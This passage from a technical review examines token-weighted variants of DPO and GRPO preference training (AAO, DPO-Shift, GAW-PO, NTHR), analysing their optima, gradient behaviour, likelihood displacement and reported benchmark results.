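which is negative for any policy other than the reference model. Even a move straight to the population optimum would lower the average. In their runs, the implicit rewards of both responses fell when this fine-tuning came first, and the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero when it didn't. The argument can't explain every case, because the one-word tests also produced falls without the fine-tuning.

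Both responses can therefore lose probability without any change in the optimum. The trained policy may still be far from that optimum, as it clearly was in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they picked the winner at random between two responses of the same kind. Under those labels, any two refusals are equally good, while refusing beats complying in the remaining pairs. The population optimum for such preferences must refuse more often than the reference model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports the same conclusion by deriving an optimum that reweights the reference model according to how often a response is chosen relative to how often it is rejected. The trained models refused less often, so the cause must be incomplete constraints from the data, the path of training or the limits of the network.

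With one prompt and one-token answers, the chosen token can lose probability when the hidden vector $h$ changes during training, but not when $h$ is frozen. This difference comes from the path training takes, because freezing $h$ changes neither the loss nor the set of distributions the model can reach. As long as $h$ isn't zero, the unembeddings alone can produce any distribution over the vocabulary. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the problem to the training path. It traces squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and reduces it with a different optimization method.

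Slack and path work together. When many policies have the same loss, the path determines which of them training reaches. To separate them from a shifted optimum, one would need a task with few enough answers to list, such as the one-word tests, and with rewards fixed in advance. The KL-regularized optimum is then a short calculation, and an experimenter could proceed in three steps:

1. Compare every answer with every other, including "No" with "Yes", and label the pairs at the rates the rewards imply. Train until the loss reaches its lowest possible value, which these rates determine. Ordinary DPO must then arrive at the calculated optimum. If a token-weighted loss settles at a different policy under the same conditions, the weights have moved the optimum.
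2. Remove all comparisons except "No" with "Never", keep their labels at the same rates, and train to the new minimum from several starting points, with the reference model in the loss unchanged. The spread in the probability of "No" measures the slack.
3. Keep the data and the starting point fixed, and vary only the optimizer, the learning rate or which parameters can move. Differences between runs with the same loss come from the path.

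Listing every answer is impossible for a full-sized model, but researchers can run a partial test by sampling responses from the trained policy, especially ones that have gained probability, and asking people to compare them with the chosen responses. At ordinary DPO's population optimum, β times the difference in log-ratios equals the log-odds of the preference. If a response has gained probability relative to the chosen one but people prefer the chosen one, the policy isn't at that optimum. Retraining with the new comparisons added would show whether missing data caused the mismatch. If the mismatch remains after the loss has stopped falling, the more likely causes are the loss itself, including any token weights, and a network that can't represent the optimum.

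## Downweighting words that both responses share: Ambiguity Awareness Optimization

When two responses differ by only a word or two, DPO can lower the probability of both through the identical words that follow the difference. Giving those words less weight is one possible remedy. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of the same name (AAO) that lowers the weight of any token with a close match in the other response. OTPO instead gives more weight to content that both responses share, yet its developers also report gains over DPO.

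AAO's weights depend on the pair of responses, so there may be no single policy that fits every comparison, as with dense DPO. AAO also adds a second loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, which makes it hard to tell how much the weights contribute to its results.

### From similarity scores to weights

AAO starts from the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the model takes any context into account. It compares every token in one response with every token in the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two copies of the same token. Write $F_{ij}$ for the similarity between token $i$ of one response and token $j$ of the other. The paper gives the score of token $i$ as

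$$S_i = \max_j\; \frac{F_{ij}-\min_k F_{ik}}{\max_k F_{ik}-\min_k F_{ik}}.$$

As printed, this formula gives every token a score of 1. The best match for token $i$ has similarity $\max_k F_{ik}$, so the numerator equals the denominator even when the match is poor. AAO would then treat every token as shared and give it a weight of about zero. The preference loss would stay at $\log 2$, and only the second loss would train the model.

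The surrounding text describes a more sensible normalization, over all the similarities between the two responses. If $m$ is the smallest of these and $M$ the largest, the score becomes

$$S_i = \frac{\max_j F_{ij}-m}{M-m}.$$

The experiments presumably used something like this. If the responses share any token, $M$ is 1 and every exact copy has a score of 1.

Two thresholds, $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the larger, then determine the weight:

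$$w_i = \begin{cases}(1-S_i)^2 & \text{if } S_i > a \quad\text{(shared)}\\ 1 & \text{if } b \le S_i \le a\\ 1+S_i & \text{if } S_i < b \quad\text{(distinctive)}\end{cases}$$

The paper prints the middle condition as $a < S < b$, which no score can satisfy. A small network sets the thresholds from the language model's output. Gradient descent can't train the thresholds through jumps, so AAO replaces the jumps with very steep curves.

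The table shows the weights for thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, the values that Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) used when they re-ran the method in *GAW-PO*.

| Score S | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |

Li and colleagues say that the rule for distinctive tokens emphasizes the words most likely to reflect the preference. But within that group, the weight rises with similarity, so the most distinctive tokens get the smallest increase, and a token with a score of 0 has the same weight as one in the middle group. A decreasing formula such as $2-S$ would fit the description better. The increase is small, and the main effect is the drop at the upper threshold, where the weight falls from 1 to 0.16. AAO mostly removes shared words and leaves the others close to their weight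 in DPO.

If the thresholds are learned during training, the loss can fall without the policy improving. The derivative of the preference loss with respect to the weight of a chosen token is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_w)\,\ell_t$, where $m_w$ is the weighted margin and $\ell_t$ is the token's log-ratio. If the chosen token has become less likely than under the reference model, $\ell_t$ is negative, and reducing the token's weight lowers the loss. Suppose the policy has moved toward "two cups" when the correct caption is "three cups". Lowering the threshold $a$ until both numbers count as shared would reduce the loss without correcting the policy. The effect may be small because two thresholds can't adjust every token's weight separately, but a falling loss is weaker evidence that the policy is improving when training can also lower the weights.

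### When the gradients cancel

Li and colleagues base AAO on an argument about words that appear in both responses. Training pushes the probability of such a word up in one context and down in the other, so the two gradients nearly cancel if the contexts are similar. They conclude that DPO has difficulty updating the model at these words, which slows convergence and makes it harder for the model to tell the responses apart.

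The gradients from a shared prefix cancel exactly, so giving its tokens a weight of zero changes nothing. The prefix doesn't slow learning on other tokens either, because it adds zero to the total gradient. Unlike OTPO's weights, AAO's have no fixed total, so lowering the prefix's weight doesn't change the weight of any other token.

After the first difference between the two responses, identical words follow different text, so their gradients usually cancel only in part. What remains can be harmful, like the push that made "cups" less likely in both tea captions, and AAO's weights remove it. AAO may therefore help because it removes gradients that fail to cancel, which is nearly the opposite of the stated reason. If the problem were that training hardly updates these words, a weight of zero would make it worse by removing the little that remains.

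Removing these words also changes what the loss fits. In the tea example with made-up log-ratios, plain DPO had a margin of 0.480, with 0.550 from the number and −0.070 from the later words. Giving "three" and "two" a weight of 1 and every shared word a weight of 0 makes the margin 0.550. The missing −0.070 came mainly from "cups" becoming less likely after "three" and more likely after "two". Under AAO, that shift could continue without affecting the preference loss. At the population optimum of ordinary DPO, the log-ratios of all the words together must match the reward gap, whereas AAO would require the number alone to match it.

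Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is incomplete and suggest tracking the gradients of shared words during training. This could show how often the gradients cancel and whether the remainder helps or harms the chosen response.

### Matching words without their context

Dutulescu and colleagues object that input embeddings ignore context, so a token in the rejected response counts as shared if the same token appears anywhere in the chosen one. In their arithmetic example, the rejected solution uses a wrong operand, 2. The chosen solution also contains a 2 elsewhere, so AAO would treat the mistake as shared content.

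The problem is more extreme when two responses differ only in word order. "I think Sydney is larger than Canberra" and "I think Canberra is larger than Sydney" contain exactly the same words, so every score is 1 and every weight is 0. The preference loss is then $\log 2$ whatever the policy does, so AAO's weighted comparison provides no gradient from this pair. The same would happen with any preference that depends only on word order, such as which of two people owes the other money. Ordinary DPO can learn from the Sydney and Canberra pair because the first city name has a different probability in each sentence.

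Near matches can also cause trouble, because words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, and the words that decide a preference are often of the same kind, such as two cities, two numbers, or "yes" and "no". Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" have a similarity score of 0.7. With an upper threshold of 0.6, both count as shared, and their weight is 0.09. The model would learn the difference about 11 times more slowly at first, but at the population optimum the odds of Canberra would be 9^11.1 to 1, which is almost certain, instead of 9 to 1. In the earlier example, a weight of five on the city had the opposite effect, making early learning faster but the optimum less decisive.

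When the chosen response is a shortened version of the rejected one, the weights stop the preference loss from directly making the chosen response more likely. Suppose the chosen caption is "The table holds three cups." and the rejected one is "The table holds three cups and a spoon." All the words in the chosen caption also appear in the rejected one, so they have weights of 0. The preference loss then depends only on "and a spoon", which training makes less likely. This avoids a problem with dense DPO, where the opening kept a substantial coefficient after a deletion. But only AAO's second loss can directly make the chosen caption more likely.

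### Gains over DPO and random weights

Li and colleagues tested AAO on Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used two versions of each, a base version fine-tuned only on example answers and an instruction-tuned version, and trained both for one pass over UltraFeedback. As a control, they ran DPO with random token weights. The table gives win rates in percent, which are length-controlled for AlpacaEval.

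| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, random | AlpacaEval, AAO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 22.5 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama instruct | 45.9 | 36.4 | 48.1 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 42.7 |
| Mistral base | 20.5 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| Mistral instruct | 32.6 | 30.1 | 36.7 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 24.2 |

AAO beat DPO in every comparison, and the Arena-Hard gains on the Llama models were large. In a separate safety test, Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text, classified 91.3 percent of the Llama base model's responses as harmless after AAO, compared with 83.1 percent after DPO.

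Some of the improvement may come from longer answers. On the Llama base model, AAO beat DPO by 8.9 points on raw AlpacaEval and by 5.9 points after the correction for length. Arena-Hard has no such correction. Length is a less likely explanation for the instruction-tuned Llama, which gained 13 points on Arena-Hard but less than one on raw AlpacaEval. The DPO and AAO runs may also have used different training settings, because Li and colleagues took each baseline's settings from its original paper and chose their own for AAO.

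Random weights are a weak control because, besides emphasizing arbitrary words, they can stop shared words from cancelling. If "The" at the start of both responses has a weight of 0.3 in the chosen one and 0.8 in the rejected one, its log-ratio has a coefficient of −0.5β, and training makes the opening less likely for no reason. AAO avoids this because it gives exact copies the same weight in both responses. This noise may explain why the random run scored 9.5 points below DPO on the instruction-tuned Llama. Li and colleagues don't describe how they drew the random weights, or whether that run included AAO's second loss. A better control would use the same random weight for each opening token in both responses. Another would give every token AAO's average weight, which would show how much of the gain comes from a weaker coefficient overall.

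### A second loss that raises the chosen response

Li and colleagues introduce the second loss, which they call auxiliary, to train the thresholds. One part is a reward loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}),$$

which is the usual loss for fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses. It contains neither the token weights nor the thresholds, so as printed it can't train the thresholds at all. It can only train the language model.

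The other part is a contrastive loss, the average cosine similarity between the weighted representations of tokens in the two responses. The weights have no effect here either, because cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the vectors, and multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. The model can reduce this loss only by making the two responses' representations less alike. If these representations are the model's internal vectors, this might reduce likelihood displacement regardless of the weights, since Razin and colleagues found that overlap between such vectors predicts displacement.

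The reward loss could easily dominate training. At the start of DPO, the gradient of each chosen token has a coefficient of $\beta/2$, or 0.05 if β is 0.1, while in the reward loss the coefficient is 1. Li and colleagues report neither AAO's β nor a factor that scales down the reward loss. If they added this loss at full strength with a β of 0.1, it would push up each chosen token 20 times as hard as DPO does at the start, including the shared words that AAO removes from the preference loss.

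The reward loss changes the optimum even if every token weight is 1. In the choice between two cities, with an evenly split reference model and a β of 0.1, the population optimum of ordinary DPO gives Canberra a probability of practically 100 percent. Adding the reward loss at full strength lowers this to 93 percent, because fine-tuning on chosen responses pulls the policy toward their frequency in the data, and Canberra is chosen in 90 percent of the comparisons.

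The effect on unlabelled answers is larger. In the earlier data with ten comparisons of Canberra and Sydney and a β of 1, DPO's loss left the probability of Melbourne undetermined. With the reward loss added, the only policy that minimizes the total gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 10 percent and Melbourne zero. Melbourne gets zero even if people would have preferred it, because fine-tuning takes probability from every response that is never chosen in the data. Fine-tuning can prevent likelihood displacement, but it does so by changing the objective.

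### A sharper distribution

Li and colleagues also report that AAO reduces the squeezing effect, in which making an unlikely response even less likely moves probability to the tokens that were already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect grows during DPO because the rejected response keeps becoming less likely.

The evidence is a plot of token probabilities after each method. The most likely token had a lower probability after DPO than after AAO, and DPO's distribution had higher entropy (5.965 compared with 5.616), meaning that its probability was spread more evenly. If the units are nats, these values correspond to an even choice among about 390 and 275 tokens, respectively. Li and colleagues interpret DPO's flatter distribution as squeezing.

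But squeezing makes a distribution more concentrated, so it should lower the entropy. In the earlier four-token example, where the leading token rose from 80 to 89 percent, the entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.41 nats. By this measure, AAO's distribution looks more squeezed than DPO's. A concentrated distribution isn't necessarily a problem, since it may concentrate on good answers. The reward loss should also produce one by making the chosen text more likely. Testing for squeezing would require tracking the probabilities of the chosen response and of the model's most likely response during training, as Ren and Sutherland did.

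### Separating the weights from the second loss

Li and colleagues tested AAO without the contrastive loss, without the reward loss, and without either. The full method did best on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the paper shows the scores only in a bar chart without numbers.

The run without either part is the most informative because the token weights are its main difference from DPO. If it clearly beats DPO with the same training settings, the weights help on their own. The drop from the full method to this run shows how much the auxiliary loss adds when the weights are present. Measuring how much of AAO's gain the auxiliary loss could produce alone would require a run with that loss and every weight set to 1. If that run scored close to 41 on Arena-Hard for the Llama base model, the weights would have contributed little. None of these runs could show whether the weights speed up learning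 or move the optimum, because the optimum for these tasks is unknown.

A comparison of weight formulas gives some evidence that the weights matter. On the Llama base model, five other curves relating similarity to weight scored between 24.7 and 38.8 on Arena-Hard, against 41.0 for AAO's own curve and 26.0 for DPO. If all these runs included the auxiliary loss, it can't explain the differences between them. The two best alternatives changed only the weights of the middle group and scored 2 to 4 points below AAO's curve. But different curves also produce different average weights, which act like changes to β, so the comparison doesn't show that similarity identifies the right words.

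Dutulescu and colleagues came closer to testing the weights alone when they used AAO to train OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 209,000 preference pairs. They fixed the thresholds, which removed the stated reason for the auxiliary loss, and their list of settings for AAO doesn't include that loss. AAO's weights gave no advantage over DPO in this test. On 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, AAO averaged 40.5, compared with 41.0 for DPO and 39.9 before training. It scored below DPO on nine of the 11, mostly by less than a point. This doesn't contradict the results of Li and colleagues, whose chat tests measure different abilities.

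## Softening the penalty on rejected tokens: DPO-Shift and GAW-PO

AAO lowers the weight of shared words in both responses. DPO-Shift and GAW-PO leave every chosen token at DPO's weight of 1 and reduce only the weights in the rejected response. This is meant to prevent likelihood displacement. If lowering the rejected response's likelihood also lowers the chosen one's, a weaker push on the rejected response should reduce that drop. But the same response then has one score when it is chosen and another when it is rejected, which changes the optimum even if all the tokens in a response share one weight.

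### One factor for the whole rejected response

In DPO-Shift, from February 2025, Yang and colleagues multiply the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor $c$, usually a little below 1. Write $s(y)$ for the implicit reward $\beta\log\rho(y)$. The new margin is

$$s(y_w) - c\,s(y_l) \;=\; \big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big] + (1-c)\,s(y_l).$$

The bracket is DPO's margin, and the last term is a bonus for the rejected response. If training raises both log-ratios by $k$, DPO's margin stays the same, but the full margin grows by $(1-c)\beta k$. The loss therefore rewards making both responses more likely.

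The normalizing sum $Z(x)$ also stops cancelling. Yang and colleagues start from DPO's formula for the reward, which includes $\beta\log Z(x)$. With the factor in place,

$$r(x,y_w) - c\,r(x,y_l) = s(y_w) - c\,s(y_l) + (1-c)\,\beta\log Z(x),$$

and their loss leaves out the last term. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that methods that score one response at a time have to learn this term, because nothing cancels it.

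Unlike in the Bradley-Terry model, the zero point of the reward scale affects the predicted preferences here, because adding 1 to every reward adds $1-c$ to every margin. One could defend the omission by choosing the zero point so that $\log Z(x)$ is zero for every prompt, but that choice can change the predicted preferences.

The predictions can also contradict each other. Suppose the reference model gives Canberra and Sydney 10 percent each, the policy gives them 40 percent each, β is 1 and $c$ is 0.5. Both implicit rewards are $\log 4$, so the margin is $\log 2$ whichever city is treated as the preferred answer, and each city has a predicted two-thirds chance of beating the other. If the policy gave each city 2.5 percent instead, both chances would be one third. The two chances sum to 1 only when the implicit rewards sum to zero.

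A sum below 1 could mean that people sometimes decline to choose. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the Bradley-Terry model to allow this, but its model rules out sums above 1 and requires the chance of winning to depend on a difference between two utilities. SimPO's fixed margin meets both conditions. DPO-Shift meets neither. It fails the second because a response compared with itself has a utility difference of zero, but its chance of winning under DPO-Shift would be $\sigma((1-c)\,s(y))$, which varies with its score.

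### Why no policy fits all the comparisons

The same problem affects any loss that weights tokens differently in chosen and rejected responses. Let $S^+(y)$ be a response's weighted score when it is chosen and $S^-(y)$ its score when it is rejected, and suppose neither depends on the opponent. To predict the true preferences in both orders, a policy needs

$$S^+(y)-S^-(y') = r(y)-r(y') \quad\text{and}\quad S^+(y')-S^-(y) = r(y')-r(y).$$

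Let $D(y) = S^+(y)-S^-(y)$. Adding the two equations gives $D(y)+D(y')=0$. If three responses are all compared with each other, each pair of their $D$ values must sum to zero, so all three values are zero.

In DPO-Shift, $D(y)$ is $(1-c)\,s(y)$, so with three or more responses and $c$ below 1, an exact fit requires every implicit reward to be zero. Such a fit exists only if people have no preference among the responses. Otherwise, training reaches a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

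Suppose three answers are equally good, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. Eighty percent of the comparisons are between the first two answers, and each of the other two pairs accounts for 10 percent. Ordinary DPO's population optimum is one third each, whatever these frequencies are. The third answer's probability falls to 31 percent with $c$ = 0.95 and to 19 percent with $c$ = 0.5, only because people compared it less often.

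DPO-Shift removes the freedom that permits likelihood displacement under DPO, but it does so by pushing every answer that appears in no comparison to zero probability. In the earlier three-city data, DPO left Melbourne's probability undetermined. Moving probability from Melbourne to the other two cities, in proportion to their current probabilities, raises both of their log-ratios equally. For any $c$ below 1, this increases every margin in the data, so even with $c$ = 0.999 the loss is lowest when Melbourne has zero probability. With $c$ = 0.95, the minimum is 90 percent Canberra and 10 percent Sydney. AAO's fine-tuning loss had the same effect on uncompared answers.

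### A higher chosen probability for a smaller margin

Real runs stop well before this optimum, so the effect of $c$ on each update matters too. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. One small step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - c\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle g_w,g_l\rangle - c\,\|g_l\|^2.$$

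Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) analysed the case $c = 1$ in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Both responses become less likely if $\|g_w\|^2 < \langle g_w,g_l\rangle < \|g_l\|^2$. If instead $\|g_l\|^2 < \|g_w\|^2$, both can become more likely. In their experiments the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which fits the common finding that both probabilities fall.

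A factor below 1 makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to rise but harder for the rejected one's to fall. The table uses made-up values of 1 for $\|g_w\|^2$, 1.5 for $\|g_l\|^2$ and 1.05 for the overlap.

| Factor $c$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | +0.21 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | +0.37 | +0.15 | 0.22 |

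In the last row, training makes the rejected response more likely. Yuan and colleagues point out that this is a serious failure when the rejected response is unsafe.

Yang and colleagues proved a version of this trade-off and measured both sides of it on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The overlap was positive for most pairs, as reported earlier, so softening the penalty should help the chosen response. For 81.7 percent of the pairs, it should also slow the growth of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Their proof assumes that the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in front of the gradient is the same as in DPO, which is exactly true only at the start of training. Later, when the rejected response has become less likely, $c$ makes the margin smaller, so the gradient stays larger for longer.

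The DPO-Shift experiments used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, with values of $c$ from 0.5 to 0.99, and the results followed the predicted trade-off. Lower values gave the chosen responses higher probability, but the implicit reward ranked fewer test pairs correctly. At 0.99, the chosen responses were clearly more likely than under DPO, with almost no loss of accuracy. DPO's loss doesn't change when both log-ratios change by the same amount, which may be why such a small bonus has a visible effect.

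At $c$ = 1.05, Llama 3 quickly broke down and produced unreadable text. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the positive overlap. The margin formula suggests another reason: when $c$ is above 1, the extra term changes sign, and the loss rewards making both responses less likely. This reward has no limit because log-probabilities can fall indefinitely, whereas the reward for making both responses more likely when $c$ is below 1 is limited because probabilities can't exceed 1.

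The effect on answer quality is less clear. GPT-4o scored the models on MT-Bench:

| Setting | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $c$ = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $c$ = 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| $c$ = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $c$ = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $c$ rising from 0.95 to 1 during training | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on each model, and only 10 of the 32 runs beat DPO. The best setting also differed between the models, so the small gains could easily come from picking the best of many runs.

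Two other results favour DPO-Shift more strongly. On chosen responses from the test set, its perplexity at $c$ = 0.95 was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among 19 options at each token. The lower perplexity confirms that DPO-Shift raises the probability of chosen text, but doesn't necessarily mean that the model's own answers are better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge also rated DPO-Shift's answers above DPO's when $c$ was close to 1. However, the judge's prompt included the dataset's reference answer and instructions to reward closeness to it, which favours a method that stays near the chosen text.

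DPO-Shift barely reduced displacement in a later test. *Gradient-Gated DPO* trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 5,000 dialogue pairs. The chosen responses lost 10.6 in log-probability under DPO-Shift and 11.9 under DPO, and unrelated responses lost about 25 under DPO-Shift and 28 under DPO. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.8 under DPO-Shift and 14.5 under DPO.

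*Gradient-Gated DPO* addresses this by setting the factor separately for each pair and lowering it as the rejected response becomes improbable. In one version, the factor can fall below 0.01. On the same Pythia model, the chosen responses then gained 1.2, while the gap grew by 8.5. They also gained in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The derivation above still applies, because the rejected score has a smaller coefficient than the chosen one. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) instead limit the rejected response's influence with a bound that they say preserves DPO's original optimization structure.

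### GAW-PO: a separate weight for each rejected token

DPO-Shift softens the penalty on a wrong number as much as the penalty on the correct words around it. GAW-PO, which Dutulescu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is meant to soften the penalty mainly on tokens where it would harm the chosen response. Since $g_l$ is the sum of the gradients of the rejected response's tokens, the overlap $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is a sum with one term per token. GAW-PO estimates each token's share of the overlap and gives less weight to tokens with a large positive share.

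It computes the weights once, before training:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters, a low-rank adapter, to the frozen starting model. All gradients are taken with respect to these roughly 160 million parameters, because using all 7 billion would cost too much. The adapter plays no part in the later training.
2. For each chosen response, add up the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, each divided by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this division, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum. The result is the pair's chosen direction, and its average over all pairs is the dataset's chosen direction.
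3. For each rejected token, take the dot product of its gradient with both directions, and let $s_t$ be the larger one. A positive value means that penalizing the token would also push down chosen text, either in the same pair or across the dataset.
4. Divide by the largest absolute score in the same rejected response and apply a sigmoid:

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

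Training then uses the token-weighted DPO loss, with these weights on the tokens of the rejected response and a weight of 1 on every token of the chosen response. Computing the weights for the whole dataset took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run.

Because the method uses context, it can give the same word different weights in different places. In one rejected chemistry answer, it gave "acid" a low weight where the word was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. AAO matches words, so it can't distinguish these two uses.

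### A penalty cut in half

The weights let conflicting tokens keep more of DPO's penalty. After the division, every score is between −1 and 1, so the weights can only run from $\sigma(-1)$ to $\sigma(1)$, or **from 0.27 to 0.73**. This is much narrower than the range of 0 to 1 that Dutulescu and colleagues describe. The heaviest token can count at most 2.7 times as much as the lightest. A token whose gradient has nothing in common with chosen text gets 0.5, even though penalizing it would do no harm.

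One token with an extreme score can make the other tokens' weights nearly equal. For example, scores of 10, 2, 0.5 and −1 in a response give weights of 0.27, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52. Only the last token conflicts with the chosen text, but it keeps only about half its DPO penalty.

The average weight in the training data was 0.489, so GAW-PO is close to DPO-Shift with $c$ = 0.49, plus moderate variation between tokens. This reduces the penalty much more than the values near 1 that Yang and colleagues recommend. Dutulescu and colleagues suggest adding a temperature or an offset to the sigmoid in future work. An offset could let harmless tokens keep their full penalty.

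The halved penalty also leaves the shared prefix in the margin, whereas in DPO it cancels. Each prefix token has a weight of 1 in the chosen response and $w_t$ in the rejected one, so its coefficient in the margin is $\beta(1-w_t)$, which is between 0.27β and 0.73β. Much of the training signal can therefore go into making shared text more likely, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is not exactly equivalent to the KL-regularized objective, and call it a "contrastive surrogate". The weights also depend on the paired response, so the same rejected response can have different scores when paired with different chosen responses.

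### What the weights add to the smaller penalty

The main GAW-PO experiment used the same OLMo 3 model, 209,000 preference pairs and 11 benchmarks as the test of AAO described earlier. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO, and had the highest score on eight of the 11 benchmarks. Its largest gain over DPO was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 49.8 and DPO scored 45.5. It scored lower than DPO on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with 29.8 compared with 33.3.

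That difference of 0.97 points doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. A second experiment used the higher rate for both methods and varied β from 0.2 down to 0.002. At the larger values of β, including the 0.1 of the main experiment, the two methods performed similarly, so the learning rate may explain much of the difference.

DPO did best at a β of about 0.02 and got worse as β decreased further, losing almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β decreased and reached its best average at 0.002, above any DPO run in the sweep. At that β, predicting a 90 percent preference requires a log-ratio gap of about 1,100. The chosen response's probability cannot exceed 1, so most of that gap has to come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability, which has no lower limit.

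Halving the penalty slows that fall but moves the target further away. If the chosen log-ratio stays the same, the rejected log-ratio has to fall by 1,100 under DPO and by about 2,250 with a weight of 0.489. GAW-PO's stability must therefore come from the path training takes and from the extra reward for likely text.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested a constant weight, but only at β = 0.002. They gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, which is the same as DPO-Shift with that factor. In another run, they drew the weights at random between 0 and 1. They also tried a variant of GAW-PO that uses two directions instead of the single dataset direction. The last column is the average of all the benchmarks except HumanEval+, a coding test.

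| Rejected-token weights | All 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 | 45.1 |
| GAW-PO, two dataset directions | 46.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| Constant, 0.489 | 45.7 | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 43.5 |

The constant weight prevented most of DPO's collapse, so the smaller penalty accounts for most of the benefit at this β. The choice of tokens added 2.1 points, more than half of which came from HumanEval+. That benchmark seems very sensitive here, since changing only the dataset directions lowered its score by 12 points and left the other ten benchmark scores almost unchanged. On those ten benchmarks, the choice of tokens added about one point.

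The random weights are a harsher control than they seem, because they vary over the full range from 0 to 1. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights within each response would have kept their average and spread. Testing a constant weight at β = 0.1, a more usual setting, would also have shown whether the choice of tokens matters there.

The argument for GAW-PO is that it protects the chosen response, but Dutulescu and colleagues don't report log-probabilities for the chosen or the rejected response. We can't tell from their benchmark scores whether the method reduced likelihood displacement.

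### The same idea in group-based reinforcement learning

NTHR, an earlier method, applies the idea to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method widely used to train reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It penalizes every token of a wrong answer equally, including tokens in correct steps. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rises after an update, or even falls. In many of these cases, the wrong answers were nearly right.

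NTHR scores each token of a wrong answer against all the correct answers in its group. For each token in those correct answers, it multiplies the inner product of the two tokens' hidden vectors by the similarity of the model's prediction errors at their positions, then adds up the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, NTHR multiplies the wrong-answer token's penalty by a factor below 1. In one wrong answer about odd primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belonged to correct steps.

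In single-update tests on three small models, removing the penalty from the selected tokens made the correct answer's log-probability rise more on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. Unlike GAW-PO's benchmark results, these tests are direct evidence that the token selection protects correct answers.

After full training, the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

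| Model | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The gains are consistent but small. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the score on the AMC benchmark rose by 12.5 points, while changes on the other four benchmarks nearly cancelled out. Removing every penalty on wrong answers gave a score of 39.8 on the Qwen2.5-Math model, which is worse than GRPO, so the penalties do help the model learn.

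Softening penalties is less likely to change the optimum in GRPO than in DPO. A policy that answers every question correctly has no wrong answers to penalize, so it remains a stable endpoint whatever weights NTHR uses. DPO has no such endpoint, because its loss fits the weighted scores to the preferences. The argument for GRPO assumes that the model can reach such a policy and that there is no KL penalty, which would have to be balanced against the softened updates.

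*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It finds that wrong answers do the most harm when they resemble correct ones and the model already assigns them low probability.

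## Weights meant to correct the data: TIS-DPO, TGDPO, SparsePO and PORT

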